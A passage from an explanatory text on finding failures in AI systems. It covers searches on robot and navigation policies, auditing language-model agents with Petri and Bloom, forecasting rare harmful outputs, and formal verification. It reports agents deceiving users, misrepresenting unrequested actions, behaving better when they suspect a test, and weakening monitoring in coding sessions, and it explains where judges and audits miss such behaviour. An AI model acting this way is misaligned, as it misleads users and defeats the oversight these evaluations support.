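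Size probably explains much of this. The adversary's tasks had to be small enough for software to check within a minute. In most of the puzzles, no training task had more than 65 objects, whereas test tasks had up to 19,615. The failures were in tasks the search could not reach. The Nomystery rules may also have been slow rather than wrong, since a version that remembered the choices it had already tried solved five tasks. Drexler and colleagues compared their results with those of other planners but not with results from random task settings, so it is unclear how much the adversary contributed.

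A language model can also propose a general weakness instead of individual tasks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, did this with three systems that look for a named object in simulated houses. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro descriptions of 15 successful and 15 failed episodes, with measurements such as the number of rooms and the length of the route. The model then wrote five possible weaknesses as short Python functions. One function computed the "blind-path ratio", the share of the shortest route that the robot must travel before the object comes into view.

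A language model can produce a plausible story about almost any 30 episodes, so Zhang and colleagues tested each function on the whole set of recorded episodes. They accepted it only if it passed four checks:

- It gives a value for at least 95% of episodes, and the value varies.
- Its rank correlation with every weakness already accepted is below 0.85.
- Success rates differ by at least 10 percentage points between the third of episodes with the lowest values and the third with the highest. The difference must be statistically significant, and it must keep its direction and reach 5 points in the 30% of episodes held back.
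- It improves a statistical prediction of success beyond what the accepted weaknesses already provide.

The strongest weaknesses passed easily. For a policy that had learned by trial and error in the same simulator, success differed by 28.5 points depending on how much of the target's room had a clear view of the target. Depending on the blind-path ratio, success differed by 37.3 points for Uni-NaVid, a model that navigates from video, and by 37.6 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't prove that the blind stretch itself causes the failures, because routes with long blind stretches probably differ in other ways too.

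Knowing the weakness halved the number of candidate target placements that Zhang and colleagues had to search, from 8,400 with an unguided search to 4,200, to find the same number of hard ones. Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor gave much larger reductions, but Zhang and colleagues' search had less room to improve because the navigation policies already failed on 18% to 59% of ordinary episodes.

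Training on the selected houses raised the first policy's success rate from 82.1% to 85.4%, while training on the houses where it succeeded least often raised it to 82.4%. This is some evidence that the diagnosis was right. For Gemini, the advantage over a hard example was only 1.9 points on 300 test episodes, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues kept only houses where the policy succeeded two or three times out of five, since a policy learns little from tasks it never solves. An evaluator would also want the houses where it failed every time, after checking that the object was reachable.

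### Auditing a language-model agent

Searches on language-model agents often look for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving a user, rather than failed tasks. In October 2025 Anthropic released *Petri*, an open-source tool for such searches, and tried it on 14 models. One language model, the auditor, searches by talking to the tested model, the target, and a third model judges the conversation.

1. The evaluator chooses a behaviour, such as hiding a mistake.
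2. The evaluator writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation in which the behaviour might appear. For example, an agent that reconciles invoices might discover that its own earlier error has cost the company money.
3. The auditor turns this into a scenario, with instructions for the target and a set of tools. It then plays the user and invents the tools' output. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
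4. The judge scores the transcript for the chosen behaviour and others.
5. The evaluator reads transcripts, rewrites the seeds that produced implausible or uninformative conversations, and runs them again.

The auditor adapts automatically within a conversation, but people do much of the revision between conversations.

Two months later, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced Bloom, which automates more of the writing. The evaluator describes a behaviour, and a language model works out how it might appear, writes many different scenarios and runs them without backtracking. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the elicitation rate, which is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for discovering behaviours and Bloom for measuring how common they are.

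Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, includes Bloom and lets evaluators change the auditor and the target separately. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes how the two tools work together. Bloom turns a description of a behaviour into seed instructions and scoring criteria, and Petri runs the audits. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see Petri's results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

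Petri and Bloom search by prompting general-purpose models. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead trained models specifically to search. Given a behaviour, their investigator generates prompts likely to produce it. The investigator takes effort to train, but it can then propose prompts for a new behaviour without a new search.

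Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has also used trial-and-error learning to train investigators that write realistic prompts, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. It uses them to calculate a lower bound on how often and how strongly a behaviour occurs. To see how a search can give such a bound, suppose it finds a kind of prompt that makes up a millionth of what people write and produces the behaviour half the time. The overall rate must be at least one in two million, whatever happens on other prompts. This calculation needs an estimate of how common the prompts are, and the true rate could be much higher than the bound.

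### What the audits found

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seed instructions with two different auditors, for a total of 362 conversations per target, and three judges scored each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse, unlike earlier generations. Grok 4 deceived users more often. It repeatedly took significant actions that nobody had requested, then misrepresented them when the auditor asked.

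Bloom's tests of 16 models covered four behaviours, including a model's tendency to favour itself when it is supposed to be a neutral judge. Claude Sonnet 4 did this less when it had more time to reason. It increasingly recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, rather than choosing the other options more evenly. A score alone would not have shown which of these changes had occurred.

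Bloom's sabotage test gives the target an explicit instruction to carry out a harmful side task in secret. A high score therefore shows that the model can and will follow such an instruction, but not that it would sabotage anything on its own initiative.

Researchers can plant flaws to learn what these searches miss, as they can for searches on image classifiers. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 study, tested this on a model with a hidden flaw. A single investigating agent identified the flaw in only 13% of attempts, partly because it fixed on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Another agent, which builds tests for a named behaviour, distinguished models with and without the behaviour in 88% of runs. It erred mostly on subtle or rare behaviours. An evaluator is much more likely to find a problem after guessing what it might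 be.

Gupta and colleagues planted ten quirks through hidden instructions to the target, and Bloom separated nine of the altered models from the originals. The tenth quirk was self-promotion, which the original model showed just as often. These quirks are fairly easy to find, because the hidden instructions apply to every conversation and so produce frequent failures. But the choice of searcher still made a large difference. One quirk made the target more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 running the conversations, the altered and original models differed by about 1 point on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 points for the other searchers. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk wasn't there.

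### Checking the judge

A judge model can misread a conversation, so its scores need checking against people's. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with scores from 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge and the people ranked the transcripts in the same order. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores, which is useful for a measure that depends on a threshold.

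The check used only 40 transcripts, so a correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value from about 0.75 to 0.93. Those transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four for each, so the result is weak evidence about any one behaviour. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these same two models, which probably helped the two models rank highest.

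A rank correlation can also be perfect when the elicitation rate is wrong. Suppose people score four conversations 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the judge gives each one 2 points more. The order is identical, but people score one conversation at 7 or above and the judge scores three that high. Repeating the judgement wouldn't reveal the error, because a judge can give the same wrong score each time. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score when it judged the same transcript again, while GPT-5 often did.

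False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations contain the behaviour, and the judge catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag about 59 conversations, about 50 of them false alarms, and the reported rate will be 5.9% instead of 1%. A search makes this worse if it uses the judge's score as its objective, because it will favour conversations that the judge misclassifies, just as a search in a simulator exploits the simulator's faults. People should therefore read the failures that matter and a random sample of the conversations that passed, since any behaviour the judge missed will be in the conversations that passed.

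Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to decide whether code works or a difficult mathematical answer is right, because the judge model may not be able to determine this. Running the code gives better evidence of whether it works.

### Fixed prompts, searched scenarios and real use

Anthropic had already tested whether four Claude models favour themselves, by asking each to pick the best of several items, one of which carried its own name. When Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom examples in this format, it ranked the four models in the same order. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because two unrelated tests would rank four models in the same order one time in 24, and the examples made Bloom's scenarios resemble the original ones.

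Changing Bloom's settings could also change the ranking. Gupta and colleagues measured agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 and found 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they varied how much the searcher reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 ranked least biased under nearly every setting, so that finding is much more reliable than the order of the other three. Anyone who reports a Bloom score should also report the settings.

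Like other fixed tests, a fixed set of prompts makes models easier to compare but lets developers prepare for it. In 2025, researchers found that defences that had done well against fixed sets of attacks failed once a search adapted its attacks to the defences. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that weak hand-tuned attacks can make agents that play video games look robust. Their search used earlier results to adjust its attacks, and it caused an average loss of reward of 1.03 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.50 for a baseline search.

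The UK's AI Security Institute has used a design that keeps some advantages of both adversarial search and hand-built tests. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues vary 12 features of an agent's situation and estimate statistically how much each one changes the agent's behaviour, while guarding against circular analysis, a form of selection bias. This design can show which circumstances make a behaviour more likely, but only for circumstances that someone thought to include.

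None of these tests measures how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. A model will score worse for deception if half the seeds offer an opportunity to lie than if a tenth do.

Records of real use can supply the missing rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts severe cases in which an agent weakened monitoring or review without permission. Such cases appeared in 1.9% of 4,990 coding sessions in one collection and 0.0% of 3,671 in another. A judge model identified these cases too, but if false alarms accounted for the 1.9%, they would probably have appeared in the other collection as well. The difference more likely comes from who used the agents and for what, so even a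 rate from real sessions may not apply to a different group of users.

A behaviour that appears only in simulation can still be important. Anthropic calls such findings early warning signs, which developers should study before giving agents more authority. That seems right, provided an agent could plausibly encounter the scenario.

### Scenarios that look like tests

Unlike a robot in a simulator, a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. If it does, the search covers only inputs that look like tests, and finding no failures is weak evidence about the model's behaviour on other inputs.

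Some signs of a test are hard to remove. A scenario about misusing authority has to give the agent unusual authority, which may lead it to identify the scenario as a test. Other signs come from poor writing, such as a user who doesn't talk like a real person, tools whose outputs contradict each other, or a temptation that is too convenient. Anthropic tried two ways to remove these writing flaws in Petri 2.0. Before each of the auditor's messages reached the target, a classifier checked it and sent it back for a rewrite if it seemed unrealistic. Researchers also rewrote the seeds, for instance by adding realistic names and background so that the auditor had less to invent.

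On Claude models, the median reduction in how often the target said it was in a test was 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. With both, a rate of 30% would fall only to about 16%. These figures count only cases in which the target stated its suspicion. Anthropic expects that unstated recognition fell too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

Several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the more realistic scenarios. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to act, which now came later and among more routine material. A lower score could therefore mean that the model behaved well or that it never noticed the opportunity. The judge should record whether the target noticed it, and the evaluator should leave out conversations in which it didn't.

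Using real material is another way to make tests convincing. Anthropic has given its auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes replacing the short seed with a detailed plan of the environment, whose instructions and tools load automatically. Dish, an addition to Petri 3.0, goes further by running the target inside the software that developers use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* recommends Dish for realistic tests of coding agents, and ordinary Petri for testing a specific hypothesis or comparing many models. But even with Dish, the auditor still has to write a believable task.

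Evaluators can also check whether a model's recognition of the test affected their results. In Bloom's tests of whether Sonnet 4.5 favours itself, the model was less likely to do so in conversations where it suspected a test, and removing those conversations slightly raised the elicitation rate. The model may have behaved better because it suspected a test, but badly written scenarios could also explain the correlation, since they may both look like tests and fail to bring out the behaviour.

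### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to extrapolate from the small sample to the larger number of queries, even when no test answer shows the behaviour being forecast. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so their method uses each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. Two queries may both get harmless answers in a test even though *p* is 1 in 10,000 for one and 1 in a billion for the other.

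The forecast depends on how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. They assume that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the sample. Now let Q(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of *n* queries. Setting S to 1/*n* and converting the score back to a probability gives

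−ln Q(*n*) = C*n*^(−*k*), with *k* = −1/*a* and C = e^(*b*/*a*).

Since *a* is negative, *k* is positive, and the left-hand side shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The left-hand side has fallen by a third, and under the forecast's assumption it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in *n*.

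| Number of queries | −ln Q | Forecast probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Queries other than the worst one also pose a risk, because small probabilities add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

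Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, for two Claude models from 2024 and their versions from before safety training. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

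The direction of the error matters too, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Larger samples helped, and when samples of 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Measuring such small probabilities by repeating the same query would take millions of answers. For most of the experiments, the researchers instead used the model's own probabilities for each word to calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer, or of a key word in it. This is quick, but a model could give harmful information in many other words, so the true risk may be higher than calculated.

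The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries people send after release. That will be false if people learn which queries work and share them, and Jones and colleagues limited these tests to people who don't adapt. An evaluator could draw a new sample after release, but the forecast would still lag behind any change in what people ask.

The assumption about the tail is harder to check. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three known patterns, and the straight line corresponds to one of them. But the top ten queries from a sample of 1,000 may not be far enough into the tail to show the pattern that holds there. If one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that nearly always produces the behaviour, a sample of 1,000 has only a 9.5% chance of including one, and without it the ten highest scores give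 no sign that such queries exist. With the first warehouse robot, every probability in a typical sample would be exactly zero, so there would be no line to fit.

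## What a search that finds nothing shows, and when proof is possible

Suppose an evaluator runs a warehouse robot in 10,000 configurations and sees no collision. If the evaluator drew the configurations at random from the operating distribution, this result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If a searcher chose them, the result means little until the evaluator knows how good the searcher is at finding collisions.

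### Clean runs on random configurations

A policy that fails with probability *p* on a random draw passes *N* independent draws with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The evaluator wants the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate is below 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300, with 95% confidence. The 95% confidence means that a policy with a higher failure rate would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. If one run had failed, the upper limit on *p* would be about 4.7/*N*.

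The first warehouse robot, which collides once in 100,000 runs, would pass 10,000 random tests about 90% of the time. The resulting limit on its collision rate, 1 in 3,300, would be correct but too loose to reveal the flaw. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a collision. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that can tolerate one crash in 100 million miles, and it would need 300 million miles without a crash. Their median humanoid policy would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one fall, which is more episodes than it used in training.

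The rule requires independent draws, so the evaluator should count episodes, not the steps within them. It also requires a single, unchanged policy, so the count restarts from zero if a developer repairs the policy after a failure. A team that tests many policies and releases one with no failures cannot claim 95% confidence. If 100 policies all have a failure rate of exactly 3/*N*, about five will have no failures in *N* episodes by chance.

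A similar argument works for graded scores. Each random draw misses the worst 1% of the distribution with probability 0.99, so *n* draws all miss it with probability 0.99^*n*, which first drops below 0.05 at *n* = 299. For any score, after 299 random tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the worst result seen is at least as bad as 99% of the distribution. Raising that 99% to 99.9% requires 2,995 tests.

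Neither rule tells us how bad the worst case can be. The worst 1% of the warehouse's configurations includes a million of them, and 299 tests give no limit on how badly the robot does in the worst of those. In Nugent and Deng's vision tests, the largest error in 65,536 random scenes was very probably among the worst 1 in 20,000, yet on one task a search found an error about 1,200 times as large.

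### One isolated failure

A fourth warehouse robot could collide in exactly one of the 100 million configurations and keep its usual distance from obstacles in all the others, so the score couldn't guide a search to the collision. Random testing would need 300 million tests, three times the number of configurations, for a 95% chance of finding it. Random tests repeat some configurations, so about 5% would remain untried even after 300 million tests. Testing without repeats would take 95 million tests for the same chance.

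No searcher can do better than the list, because every passing run returns the same score and so gives no clue to where the collision is. If the collision is equally likely to be anywhere, any searcher, whether it evolves configurations, fits a statistical model or guesses, has a 1% chance of finding it in a million different configurations.

The same reasoning limits every search that relies only on test results. If the evaluator leaves even one configuration untried, some possible policy would produce the same test results and fail on that configuration. To rule out such a policy, the evaluator needs other information, such as how much the policy's behaviour can change between similar configurations or what calculations it performs.

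Testing every configuration is sometimes practical. A simulator that completed 1,000 warehouse runs a second would test all 100 million configurations in 28 hours. But adding a setting with ten values would increase that to 12 days, and adding a continuous setting would make testing every configuration impossible.

### When a searcher chooses the tests

The 3/*N* rule fails for an adaptive search because the search's tests are not random draws. Suppose early results suggest that heavy loads are risky, so the searcher spends all 10,000 runs at load 10. A robot that collided in every configuration with load 4 would pass them all. The rule would put the robot's failure rate below 0.03%, although it would fail in a tenth of ordinary runs.

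Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, describe search methods as best-effort, because they give no guarantee that failures are absent when the budget runs out. They consider this a major obstacle to using such methods in certification. An easy partial remedy is to reserve some of the budget for random draws. If 3,000 of the 10,000 runs are random and clean, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever the searcher does with the other 7,000. (Importance sampling can also use deliberately chosen tests, but the evaluator has to know how likely the procedure was to choose each one.)

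A search that finds nothing is evidence against a flaw to the extent that it would have found one if it existed. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the policy has a certain kind of flaw. If the searcher finds such flaws 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If it finds them 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.4/0.9, or 44%. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate the searcher's success rate.

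### Planting known failures

An evaluator can estimate it by planting known flaws, as Shu and colleagues did in an image classifier, and counting how many the searcher finds. The simplest way to plant a flaw is to wrap the policy in a few lines of code that make the policy fail whenever certain settings have chosen values. The evaluator can then control how rare each flaw is and whether the score shows any sign of the flaw before the policy fails.

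The table shows what would happen with flaws of this kind in the warehouse. The 73-run search changes one setting at a time. "Warning" means that each dangerous value brings the robot a little closer to an obstacle.

| Settings that must match | Share of configurations that fail | Found by 10,000 random tests | Found by 73-run search, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Always |
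| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Always |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | Always |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | Always |

Without the warning, the 73-run search would do slightly worse than 73 random tests. An evaluator who planted only flaws that give a warning would conclude that the search never misses a flaw. Some of the planted flaws should therefore give no warning, and some should be rare.

Planted flaws should also resemble flaws that policies really have. In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024), researchers tested a debugging tool by putting five faults into a program that trains a policy to balance a pole. They took the faults from a programmers' question-and-answer site to keep them realistic, then counted how many faults people found with and without the tool. Evaluators could similarly plant failures from earlier versions of a policy, such as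 the warehouse robot's known collision.

Random testing should also be tried on the planted flaws, because a search can find fewer of them than random testing does. *Learning How to Search* (2021) compares methods of generating tests for ordinary software by the share of known faults they detect. On one program, random generation detected 69% of the faults. A search that tried only to make the program raise errors detected 38%, probably because many of the faults produced wrong output without an error. A search that learned which measures to optimize detected 85%.

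If the searcher finds all 20 planted flaws, its miss rate is below about 14% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the 3/*N* rule. This bound applies only to flaws like the planted ones. A flaw that arises through training may give more warning than a wrapper does, or may involve a combination that nobody thought to plant. Recovery rates are most useful when they are low, because an evaluator has good reason to distrust a null result from a searcher that misses half of the planted flaws.

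### Changing the searcher and its settings

A search can fail because its settings were poorly chosen, such as how fast a learned attacker updates its strategy. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (September 2026) tested this on simulated robots whose sensor readings an attacker can alter slightly. The researchers trained policies with six different defences and attacked each with the same learned attack, using 432 combinations of settings. The most damaging 5% of combinations overlapped little from one defence to another, so an evaluator who tuned the attack on one policy and reused it on another could easily conclude that the second policy was robust when the attack was just badly tuned for it.

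The result also depends on the type of attack. One defended policy for a two-legged walker earned a reward of about 5,800 when not attacked. The strongest of 600 attackers of one type lowered this to about 4,700, which looks fairly robust, but the strongest of 432 attackers of a second type lowered it to about 1,600. On a running robot with a different defence, the first type did more harm, lowering the reward from about 5,700 to slightly below zero, while the second lowered it to about 400.

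Averaging over attackers can hide these failures. When the researchers ranked five policies by their mean or median reward across the 432 attacks, a policy that collapsed under some of them ranked first, ahead of one that never collapsed. An average over attackers depends on how many weak ones the evaluator included, so the evaluator should report the lowest result and a tail score. To save effort, the researchers also tried sampling 7, 14, 28 or 56 settings at random. None of these samples produced a stronger attack than the full grid, although the larger ones came close.

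Another check is to raise the budget and record the worst result found so far after each batch of runs. If that result is still getting worse when the budget runs out, the search stopped too early. If it has leveled off, the search may still have stopped too early, because Shu and colleagues' learned searcher and the original cyclic Go opponent both seemed stuck before they found severe failures.

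At least one search method should be new to the developers. If they trained or repaired the policy against a particular search and that search now finds nothing, this may show only that they fixed what it tends to find, as happened with KataGo. An outside evaluator can keep a search method private so that developers can't train against it, and should replace it once they have seen enough of its results to do so.

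All of this takes a lot of computation. Testing six defences against the full set of attackers took about 8,300 processor-hours for each simulated robot. Most evaluators of a policy that runs on physical machines will have to settle for a few methods and a modest number of planted flaws, so their null results will be weaker evidence.

### Covering the space with a grid

Proof becomes possible when the evaluator knows how fast the score can change. Suppose every setting runs from 0 to 1, and the score is a safety margin that is positive when the policy passes. Suppose also that changing each setting by at most *d* changes the margin by at most *L* × *d*. The evaluator tests every combination in which each setting is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Every configuration is then within 0.1 of a tested one in each setting, so if all the tested margins exceed 0.1*L*, the policy passes everywhere.

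Testing every combination of five values per setting takes 5⁸ = 390,625 tests with 8 settings, which is practical in a fast simulator. With 25 settings, the number used in Zhao and colleagues' robot-arm tests, it takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ tests, or more than 9,000 years at a million tests a second.

A full grid is wasteful where the policy is very safe. A test with a margin of 0.3*L* rules out failure within 0.3 in every setting, so the evaluator can space the tests more widely there. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018) uses the regularity of the score in a similar way to reduce the number of simulations needed to find a failure or verify that none exists. This approach can save many tests, but they must still be closely spaced where the policy nearly fails.

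Justifying *L* is harder. A robot that just clears a table edge and one that just clips it can end up in very different places, so the score may jump. Estimating *L* from the steepest change in past tests doesn't help, because the steepest place may be one that nobody tested. An estimated *L* would therefore miss an isolated failure like the fourth warehouse robot's collision, which a known *L* would exclude.

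Pedrielli and colleagues take an intermediate approach. Their algorithm divides the space into regions and fits a separate statistical model to the scores in each. If even the lowest plausible score under the model is positive, the algorithm provisionally classes the region as safe. If even the highest is negative, it classes the region as failing. Otherwise, it can divide the region and test further. The algorithm then estimates the probability that failures exist and how much of the space they occupy. This is more informative than a null result, and the method can also assess tests that another search produced. But the estimate depends on the statistical models, which would miss an isolated collision among many ordinary scores.

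### Bounding a whole region of inputs

A neural-network verifier puts a whole range of inputs through the network at once and calculates limits on the output. Because it works from the network's own calculations, it doesn't require a guess about how fast the policy's output can change.

Take a tiny invented network that sets a robot's speed from the clear distance *x* ahead, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

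speed = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.5).

The speed rises with distance up to 0.5 and then stays there. The simplest way to prove that it never exceeds 0.8 is to calculate the range of each term separately and subtract.

| Distance | First term | Second term | Limits on speed | Proves speed below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | No |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |
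| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | No |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Yes |

The limits for the whole range are too wide because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same *x*. It combines the largest value of the first term with the smallest value of the second, which can't occur together. Splitting the range reduces this error, and three smaller ranges are enough to prove the claim for every distance, including those nobody tested.

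Modern verifiers keep track of how the terms are related by bounding each one above and below with straight lines. Here max(0, *x* − 0.5) is at least *x* − 0.5, so for *x* between 0 and 1 the speed is at most *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5, which proves the claim without any splitting.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading verifier combines these steps. It first searches for an input that breaks the requirement, because one counterexample is enough to disprove it. If it finds none, it calculates limits for the whole region. If those are inconclusive, it splits the region and tries again, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. The answer is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". An evaluator should treat "unknown" like any other null result.

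As with a grid, the number of pieces produced by splitting can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of eight inputs into eight parts gives almost 17 million pieces, although a verifier splits only the pieces that need it. Verifying a network exactly is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large case.

### Failures that random testing missed

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) compared verification with random testing on policies that move around a small grid with obstacles. Each policy receives its position (with some random error), the location of its target, and four sensor readings, each showing whether a neighbouring square is blocked. The policy must not move in a direction where a sensor shows an obstacle.

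The researchers tested 25 policies for 500 random episodes each, or about 120,000 moves per policy, and saw no collisions. Verification then found that every policy broke the rule on some inputs. These inputs made up 0.05% to 0.09% of the possible inputs. When the researchers started the policies near them, 1% to 2% of runs ended in a collision.

The two results are compatible. By the 3/*N* rule, 500 episodes without a collision show only that fewer than 0.6% of episodes end in one. But if the 120,000 moves had been spread evenly over the verified inputs, even a dangerous share of 0.05% would have led to about 60 collisions. The policies evidently rarely reached the dangerous inputs on their own.

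Corsi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wheeled robot that navigates with a laser range-finder. Its policies collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs and in 17% to 23% of runs that started near the inputs that verification had found. When they started four of the policies near inputs that had made a fifth break the rules, collisions were no more common than usual. In the maze and vision studies, by contrast, inputs that made one policy fail often made others fail too. Pooling failures across policies may therefore work better for difficult situations than for small errors specific to one network.

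Verification was compared only with random testing. A search guided by how close a policy came to choosing the forbidden move might have found the same failures with much less computation. Unlike such a search, verification can also prove that a policy has no failures, but it could not do so here because every policy had some.

### How large a system can be verified

The rule in the grid world concerns a single move. Proving that a robot never crashes is much harder, because each action changes what the robot observes next, and the verifier has to track the set of possible positions through every step. Any looseness in the limits at one step makes the set larger at the next.

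In *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett compared six tools, including their own, on 12 standard problems in which a neural network controls a simulated machine. Random sampling was enough to indicate that four of the 12 requirements were false. Their tool proved six of the other eight, more than any other tool did.

| Problem | Variables that describe the machine | Hidden units in the network | Steps | Tools that proved it, of six |
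|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Simple car reaching a goal | 4 | 500 | 50 | 4 |
| Controlling a body's rotation | 6 | 192 | 30 | 3 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2 |
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 12 | 192 | 50 | 0 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | 0 |

Size is only part of the difficulty. The docking problem has four variables and simple equations of motion, but no tool could prove that its speed limit holds. For the simple car, the tools took between 13 seconds and four and a half hours. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes problems with up to 1,000 units in a single hidden layer, but still only four variables. Policies that control robot arms from camera images have billions of adjustable numbers, compared with about 3,500 for the car's network.

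The proofs also cover only small sets of starting conditions. The car starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians. Covering a 10 by 10 unit area would take 40,000 such squares for each narrow range of headings and speeds. A proof for one square covers infinitely many starting points, which no amount of testing could do, but it falls far short of showing that the car always reaches its goal.

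A verifier can prove some properties without following every step a machine takes. Engineers can look for a quantity, like the energy of a swinging pendulum, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If a verifier proves that every step within a region the machine can't leave reduces this quantity, the machine approaches the target however long it runs. Li and colleagues' tutorial covers this technique, which turns a question about unlimited time into one about a single step. Engineers still have to find a suitable quantity, and failing to find one does not show that the machine is unstable.

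All these methods work only if the evaluator can write the requirement as a formula. "The car stays 10 metres behind the one in front" is easy to write in terms of positions. Nobody has a formula for the set of camera images that contain a pedestrian, or for the conversations in which a language model misleads its user. When a policy's requirements have no formula, evaluators can sometimes verify a small component, such as a controller that limits speed, but they have to rely on testing and search for the whole system.

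### Outside the model

A proof, like a search, covers only the range of inputs that the evaluator included. If that range is too wide, it may contain combinations that can't occur, such as a clear path ahead and zero distance to the nearest obstacle, and a verifier may then report failures that no real robot could have.

Proofs about a machine's movement also depend on the equations that describe that movement. Akinwande and colleagues' car problem allows for a disturbance of at most 0.0001 to the car's acceleration, and nearly all the other problems allow for none. A light wind would disturb a real car more than that. The proofs also treat movement as a series of separate steps, so they don't rule out a collision between steps. Evaluators can allow for larger disturbances and use shorter steps, but both make the proof harder.

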